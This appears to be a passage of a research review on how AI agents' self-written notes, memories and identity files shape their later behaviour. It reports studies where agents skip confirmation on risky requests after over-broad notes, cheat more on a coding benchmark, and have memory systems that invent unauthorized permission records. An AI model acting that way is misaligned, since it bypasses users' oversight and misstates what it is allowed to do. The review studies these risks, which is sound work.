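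### How a self-description differs from an answer

A self-description is hard to check, unlike a running total. To test "I tend to be overcautious", an agent would need a record of its past decisions and a standard for how much caution each one needed. The experiments on answers can't show whether this difficulty makes a self-description more or less influential than an answer.

A self-description can also affect many more decisions than a wrong latitude, which spoils one answer. An agent's belief about its own caution is relevant every time it considers asking for permission. Suppose a note raises the chance of asking from 20% to 25%. The change is barely noticeable at any single step, but over 200 steps it adds about ten requests. Tests that ask one question per run, as most consistency tests do, could easily miss this effect.

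The largest difference is that an agent's behavior can make its self-description true, whereas Gemma's confidence has no effect on where a city is. An agent that reads that it is cautious may act cautiously, and the record of the session will then appear to confirm the note.

A record of an agent's actions is evidence of a trait only to the extent that an agent without the trait would have acted differently. Suppose a cautious agent asks permission before 75% of risky steps and an agent without that trait asks before 25%. One request for permission then multiplies the odds that the agent is cautious by 3. Now suppose a note in the context calls the agent cautious, and this leads even an agent without the trait to ask 60% of the time. If a cautious agent still asks 75% of the time, a request multiplies the odds by only 0.75/0.60, or 1.25. If the note raised the other agent's rate to 75%, a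 request would be no evidence of caution.

The note has become accurate if "cautious" describes how the agent acts with the note in its context. If the word describes the model's habits, the note may still be false, and running some sessions without it would test this.

This makes the fourth premise doubtful as a general rule. The finding that text in the context influences later text should apply to self-descriptions. Findings about the size of that influence, or how well models recover from it, may not apply, because they come from tasks in which the model's behavior didn't affect what was true.

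### Counting one observation three times

Because an agent's notes and conduct influence each other, how much should the agent believe a description that appears in several notes? The following example uses invented numbers.

An agent starts out giving even odds that it is cautious, a probability of 0.50. It then reads a note that multiplies those odds by 3, perhaps because the note reports one request for permission like the one above. The odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. In each of the next two sessions, the agent rereads the note and writes another that restates it in new words. By the fourth session there are three notes but still only one observation, so the probability should remain 0.75.

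A reader who takes the notes as independent multiplies the odds by 3 each time, which gives 3, 9 and 27. A reader might instead give each note a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. After $n$ notes, the odds and the probability are then

$$\text{odds}=3^{\,wn},\qquad P=\frac{3^{\,wn}}{1+3^{\,wn}}$$

| Notes read | Counts every note in full ($w=1$) | Gives every note half weight ($w=0.5$) | Sees that the later notes are restatements | Ignores notes ($w=0$) |
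|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The reader who counts every note in full becomes nearly certain, despite learning nothing after the first note. Ignoring the notes avoids this error but discards a real observation. Giving each note half weight only slows the error. The reader's confidence is then too low after one note, correct after two by coincidence, and too high after three. After six, it also reaches 0.96.

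The correct weight depends on where the notes came from. If each of the three recorded a separate observation, made without the earlier notes in the context, the probability of 0.96 would be correct and half weight would be too cautious. If the second and third recorded new requests that the agent made with the first note in its context, each would multiply the odds by the factor of 1.25 from above, giving odds of 3 × 1.25 × 1.25, or about 4.7, and a probability of 0.82.

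Gemma became overconfident about a latitude after seeing its own first answer, which suggests that a model can count its own words as evidence. That answer was in an assistant turn, however, so Gemma might not make the same mistake with a note. Agents may also have trouble working out how many separate observations lie behind a set of notes. In Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, agents did badly on similar questions that required working through a whole history of updates, such as how many times a value had changed, even when the full history was in the context.

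Dates on notes can make an old impression look more recent each time the agent rewrites it. When the model writes a memory file with the right kind of header, Claude Code records the time in that header, and Anthropic presents this as a sign of how current the fact is. But a restatement also gets a new date. The date of the original episode would be more useful, because three notes that cite the same permission request on the same day are clearly one observation, provided that the agent keeps the citation when it rewrites them.

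## Experiments with agents that reread a written identity

The fourth premise is that findings about answers also hold for self-descriptions, and the fifth is that changing an agent's self-description changes how the agent behaves. A few experiments test these premises fairly directly by giving agents a written identity and then editing it, letting the agents edit it, or swapping it with another agent's. Because the argument concerns agents that reread their own words, it matters who wrote the text in each experiment, and often the researchers did.

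### Restoring an edited self-description

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) asked whether an agent returns to its old behavior once someone restores its old self-description. Aineko, an agent that can edit the files describing its own character, prompted the question. Anyone can undo such an edit in seconds, but by then the agent may have saved memories that keep influencing it.

Tallam wrote two descriptions. The original told the model that it was "careful, thorough, and uncertainty-aware" and should prefer clarifying questions. The edited one told it that it was "concise, decisive, and action-oriented" and should keep caveats to a minimum. There were four conditions:

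- *Control*: the original description and no memories.
- *Edited*: the edited description and no memories.
- *Edited with memories*: the edited description, plus memories collected while it was in force.
- *Restored*: the original description again, with those memories kept.

The memories came from five messages in which a user asked for speed, for instance by saying the team hated long analysis. The agent program decided whether to store each exchange. GPT-4.1-mini then advised on five risky decisions, such as whether to release an emergency security patch that might break a customer's system. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 7.

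| Condition | Favors action | Thorough | Admits uncertainty | Fits the edited description | Fits the description in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited with memories | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Restored | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Editing the description was enough to move the fit with the edited description from 2.0 to the top of the scale. Restoring the original brought it down only to 5.4. Tallam expresses what remained as a share of the original change:

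$$\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0}=0.68$$

So about a third of the change went away. The fraction that remained was 0.65 for favoring action and 0.94 for both thoroughness and admitting uncertainty, so the model recovered almost none of its earlier thoroughness or willingness to admit uncertainty.

Tallam concludes that an agent's visible identity returns faster than its behavior. But a simpler explanation is possible, because the agent's memories recorded a user's standing request for quick, confident answers. The restored agent had a description telling it to be careful and a user who wanted speed, and its advice fell between the two. An agent that had never had the edited description might have answered the same way after the same five messages. Testing this would require a fifth condition that kept the original description throughout and had the same messages in memory. If that agent also scored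 5.4, the edit would have had no lasting effect.

The experiment is also very small. Every score is a multiple of 0.2, which is consistent with averaging five whole-number ratings, one per task. The judge read the active description before scoring each answer, which may have affected its ratings. The results give the fifth premise some support, because a few sentences about the model's character clearly changed its advice, though those sentences were closer to orders than to observations. The results don't show whether an agent treats its own words differently, because the model wrote neither description.

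The May 2026 version of the paper adds a pilot with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, covering the same four conditions, ten tasks and three repetitions, for 240 answers. A program, rather than a model judge, measured how far each answer was in meaning from the control answer to the same task.

| Model | Edited | Edited with memories | Restored | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.153 | 0.196 | 0.149 | 0.78 |
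| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.130 | 0.184 | 0.145 | 0.80 |

This can't be a successful replication, although it looks like one. The memories in the pilot were 50 short technical questions and answers that Tallam had written beforehand. They were the same whatever the description, so the edit left no trace in them. In the restored condition, the models therefore received the original description plus 50 unrelated items, and the distance from the control answers can only come from those items or from chance. The study doesn't show how much is chance, because it compared each control answer with itself, which gives a distance of zero, instead of with a second answer to the same prompt.

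The lengths of the answers suggest that the items were responsible. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,580 characters on average with the original description alone and 575 with the 50 short answers added, which it may have imitated. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate lasting effects of the edit from the effect of any added text, and plans a study of 2,700 answers that includes filler of the same length.

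*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) reports that an agent that rewrites a user's claim as guidance for itself will reuse it even on unrelated subjects, but that editing the stored note brings failures back down to the level seen within a single session. This is compatible with Tallam's result if behavior depends on whatever text is still in the context, because Tallam restored one file and left the other in place.

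### Agents that rewrite their own identity

Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) let the model edit the written identities in *MICROVERSE*. They put 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert with too little water for everyone. The researchers wrote each agent a profile describing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The characters ranged from a medic who will not refuse aid to the dying to a drifter called Mire with no moral boundaries.

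Each agent had two copies of its profile, an original that never changed and a current one that it could revise. Both appeared in the message the agent received on every turn, so an agent that revised its profile reread its own words on later turns. In this respect it resembles an agent with a SOUL.md file much more than Tallam's agent does.

Agents could revise their profiles only when the program prompted them to reflect. Each agent rated every new memory from 1 to 10 for importance. When the ratings added up to a set threshold, the program showed the agent both profiles and its most important memories and prompted it to decide whether it should change.

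In nine runs of up to 300 turns, with the threshold at 60, agents added 111 moral boundaries. The researchers later reviewed these and found that the largest group, 27 (24%), was about self-deception. For example, Sela, a teacher searching for her lost students, resolved to stop passing off her fear as caution.

In a separate experiment, Ng and colleagues ran the same 25 agents for 40 turns at each of three thresholds.

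| Threshold | Agents that revised their identity | Average turn of first revision | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 25 | 18.6 | 12 |
| 80 | 2 of 25 | 27.0 | 17 |
| 150 | 1 of 25 | 35.0 | 10 |

A higher threshold gives agents fewer chances to revise, so the pattern is expected. The agents made eight revisions in all, too few to show much about the content of revisions.

The 111 boundaries are hard to interpret for several reasons. The prompt may invite change, because it shows agents an "original self" beside a "current self", says they may come to see things differently, and ends with the instruction to "become whoever you become". The request to reflect, however, discourages change by saying that most reflections change nothing. The phrase "self-deception" appears nowhere in the prompts, but comparing two versions of oneself could naturally lead to such remarks.

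Most agents also died and could no longer revise their identities. In the three runs for which the paper gives detailed results, 3 of 75 agents survived. Hale, a water trader, began all nine runs with the same profile and died before reflecting in six of them. In one of the others, Hale revised its identity five times and eventually described itself as "capable of self-deception". The boundaries therefore come disproportionately from agents that lived long enough to build up important memories.

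There was also no run without personas, and Claude Haiku 4.5 may write this sort of moral language whatever character it plays, since its developers trained it to be helpful and harmless. Ng and colleagues had expected ruthless characters to take on rules that protect others. In the mildest of the three detailed runs, those characters gained nine boundaries overall, but just one when the researchers counted only rules that protect others.

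The study's main limitation for the fifth premise is that it measured stated identity, not conduct. The simulation recorded every action and did not enforce any agent's boundaries, so the researchers could have checked whether Seraveth, who vowed not to "rationalize inaction as strategy", acted more often afterwards. They list such checks as future work. The study shows that a model will sometimes write new self-descriptions and carry them forward, but it did not include, for comparison, an agent that received the same new boundary from someone else.

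Feeding a model's own account back to it can also make its output repetitive. In *AutoPersonas* (Li, 2026), eight models each invented 40 days of a character's life, with earlier output shaping later days. On average, between 95% and 98% of the actions repeated a type from the previous few days. Li's company builds such characters and keeps its remedy for the repetition secret. People's daily lives are repetitive too, so these figures mean little without human diaries for comparison.

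### Drift in models that read someone else's transcript

A model's account of itself can change even when it has no identity file and reads text by others. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the record of a real Claude Code programming session with 1,242 user turns. At 12 points in the session, they gave 23 models a long stretch of the record and then asked an unrelated question, such as what the model's favorite programming language was. They asked each question in a separate copy of the record and then discarded it, so no question could affect a later one.

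For comparison, the models also answered after meaningless filler of the same length. After the filler, one model said it had no preferences, but after the real record it chose Python. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they kept to an assistant's usual manner. In 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 lower after the real record. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 2.23 to 1.40, while Claude Opus 4.1 barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.93. Opus 4.1 could not have fallen much because its score after filler was already low.

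Programs such as Claude Code compact long sessions by summarizing the older part. If drift depended on the exact words of the transcript, compaction should reduce it. Ding and colleagues compared the drift before and after 169 compactions in 57 sessions. The average change was −0.03, within the margin of 0.08 that they had set in advance for "no difference", so whatever shifted the models' manner was still present after the summary.

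Claude had produced the main transcript, and the 23 models on the panel came from ten organizations, so most of them were reading another model's work. The paper says that drift from a model's own transcripts "remains untested" for all 23. Records of unrelated sessions, and records with their parts shuffled, caused similar shifts. A drifting self-description is therefore not in itself a sign that an agent is responding to its own past, because reading a lot of technical conversation may be enough to cause the drift.

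The size of the effect is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues repeated the test on all 57 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge found an average drop of 0.165, but other judges disagreed even about the direction of the change. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly drifted at all.

The same study includes a small test of the fifth premise. The researchers inserted a short exchange that told the model it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and also demonstrated a strict output format. Afterwards nearly all the models gave typical assistant answers, which is unsurprising because the exchange had told them what to say about their preferences. Compliance with four other output formats, which the exchange had not demonstrated, rose by 8.1 percentage points, but it rose as much after an exchange of the same structure that didn't mention the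 model's identity. The description changed how models talked about themselves, but there is no sign that it changed how they followed instructions.

### Swapping memories between agents

Stored text can clearly change an agent's behavior, and two experiments from November 2026 give the best evidence. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) simulated a society of 50 agents, all running on Qwen3.5-122B. Each agent had a fixed persona in its prompt and a memory that it wrote itself. In one run, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona.

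They then copied agents at saved points and exchanged either the persona or the memory between the authoritarian agent and 20 others. Both kinds of swap moved the recipient about 60% of the way towards the donor on a large set of personality measures, with a slightly larger effect from swapping the memory. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so the effects of the persona and the memory must partly overlap.

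Alisch and colleagues also restarted a running world after two agents had swapped memories and conversation histories. From its next turn, each agent ignored its own persona and behaved like the agent whose history it had received. This is a stronger result than a change in questionnaire answers.

The model had written the memories in the role of a different agent, but a recipient had no reason to doubt that they were its own. The result fits the idea that an agent takes on whatever identity its notes record, but it also fits the simpler idea that any vivid text in the context has this effect. No recipients were given the same memories as a report about someone else, which would have helped separate the two explanations. The memories contained events and opinions as well as self-descriptions, and in the restarted world the recipient also got the donor's earlier replies. All 20 pairs used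 the same donor, whose persona was far outside the normal range, so a milder difference between agents might have had much less effect.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) measured how cautiously an agent acts, which is the behavior that "I tend to be overcautious" describes. An agent doing a trivial programming chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, asked for confirmation, and the user told it to stop asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. A new session with that note in its context then received a high-stakes request with a hidden problem, and the researchers counted how often the agent went ahead without asking the user or running a check.

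Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so less than 1% of the time. With a note the same model had written, the rate was 66% to 81% for Sonnet and 35% to 58% for Opus, depending on the type of task. With the raw transcript of the chore, it was 10% to 60% across the two models.

The transcript also contains the model's own words, so authorship can't explain why notes usually had more influence. The difference seems to be that a note turns one request into a general rule. In one note, Sonnet wrote that the user did not want to be asked before actions and ended with "Just proceed." A model rated 93% of 599 such notes as broader than the instruction behind them. But how broad a note looked did not reliably predict how much harm it did, so reading an agent's notes may not reveal which ones will change its behavior.

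The strength of the effect also depends on the model and the task. In another experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests and noted how they had done it. They then faced a coding benchmark in which the only way to pass was to cheat. The notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, while Claude Fable 5's went from 18% to 19%.

These notes differ from self-descriptions because a user's wish not to be interrupted is a reason to stop asking questions, while an agent's remark about its own habits is only an observation. Liang and colleagues did not test notes about the agent itself or notes by another author.

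A record of the agent's own actions is somewhat closer to a written identity. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested the effect of writing an agent's log lines back into its history for three rounds, with neutral lines written into a control history. The model that maintained the agent's memory treated the log as evidence of what the agent was allowed to do. It created 171 permission records based only on the agent's own lines, compared with 4 in the control.

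A single round had no effect. By the third round, the agent's rate of legitimate actions was 14.3 percentage points lower than the control's, while unauthorized actions had risen by less than three points. This gradual change is consistent with a feedback loop between the agent's notes and its conduct. However, the control changed only what the lines said, not who wrote them, so the comparison doesn't show whether authorship mattered.

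### What models say about themselves and what they do

Most evidence suggests that models don't describe themselves accurately, so a note such as "I tend to be overcautious" may be false from the start. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 statements about habits typical of language models, such as refusing too often, and had each model respond to them 30 times. People then rated samples of the models' replies. The average correlation between the models' self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at 0.40, perhaps because length is easy to notice.

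Other studies have also found gaps between how models describe themselves and how they behave. *AgentHabit* (2026) compared 14 models' accounts of their typical behavior with their observed behavior on 23 measures and found only a partial match. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), self-reports predicted behavior poorly even when the scenarios closely followed the wording of the self-report statements. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found a weak match between stated and enacted values in both humans and models.

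*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that models asked about themselves describe AI assistants in general. When models were given only a description of a situation, what they said they would do had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did. More detailed questions raised this to 0.24, but other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did, with a correlation of 0.35. Two agents with quite different habits could therefore both write that they tend to be overcautious.

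These findings don't refute the fifth premise, that a description in the context has an effect, because the studies measure whether descriptions are accurate. Tallam's edited description did not describe GPT-4.1-mini accurately until the model read it, and then the model's advice matched it. But models report their own habits so poorly that asking an agent whether a note has changed it is a bad way to find out.

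Written traits had large effects on behavior when the text gave a direction, such as to minimize caveats or to proceed without asking. It probably also matters whether the text is still being loaded. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 with a persona prompt that was either resent on every turn or sent only when the session began. The paper reports that the persona disappears while "the memory of having been the persona remains", so an agent may remember an identity without acting on it. In Alisch's society, by contrast, memories alone were enough to move an agent most of the way to another's personality. The two studies used different models and measures, and it isn't clear which result is more typical.

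### The missing experiment

None of these studies ran the experiment needed to test the argument, which is to present the same self-description to an agent, once as its own and once as someone else's, and count what it does in each case.

Since identical words have identical effects whoever wrote them, the test has to compare a description in the agent's own wording with one that has the same meaning in another model's wording. But one model may simply write more forcefully. The solution is to have two models, A and B, each write a description, and to have both models read both. Let $y_{AB}$ be how often model A asks for permission after it reads B's text, and so on. The effect of reading one's own wording is then

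$$\Omega=\tfrac12\bigl[(y_{AA}-y_{AB})+(y_{BB}-y_{BA})\bigr]$$

If A's text raises every reader's rate by four points, it adds four to the first bracket and subtracts four from the second, so the forcefulness of A's text cancels out. The design resembles G. and Lindsey's grid of five models.

| What varies | Versions | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The reader's own, or another model's with the same meaning | Whether familiar wording adds influence |
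| Label | None, "you wrote this", or "another model wrote this about you" | Whether stated authorship matters |
| Route | Earlier assistant turn, user message, system prompt, or tool result | Whether the way the note arrives matters |
| Claim | Too cautious, too hasty, or a neutral remark of the same length | Whether the description changes conduct at all |

The four rows make 72 combinations for each model, plus runs with no note. An experiment of this size is feasible, since *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) collected 34,300 first actions from seven models while varying how a memory stated its source. Notes don't normally arrive in an assistant turn, but testing that placement would connect the results to the experiments on planted errors.

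The labels should differ only in the author they name, unlike those in the latitude test. The routes need the same care. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) points out that a difference in how a model responds to two whole messages does not show that the type of message caused it. One of its studies moved a claim between a tool result and ordinary text within the same turn, after the user had named both records.

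To measure conduct, the experiment should give agents long tasks that mix harmless and risky steps and count how often they ask for permission at each kind. A note that makes an agent more careful should raise the rate mainly at risky steps, while one that only makes it ask more often would raise both rates. The researchers could also ask the agent to describe itself in a copy of the session that they discard, as Ding and colleagues did, so that the question doesn't influence the task.

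The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate $p_1$ to rate $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each side of a comparison needs about

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

decisions. For a note that raises the rate of asking from 20% to 25%, that is about 1,100. If the agent's own wording then adds two more points, from 25% to 27%, detecting the addition takes about 7,500 on each side. Decisions in the same run tend to resemble one another, so the true number is higher. Tallam's first experiment had five tasks per condition.

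A second stage could follow agents over many sessions. Some would rewrite their description after each session, others would keep a fixed one, and a third group would lose theirs halfway through but keep the records of their work. If the third group wrote the same description again, and agents that had never had it did not, the description would have survived through the records of the behavior it caused.
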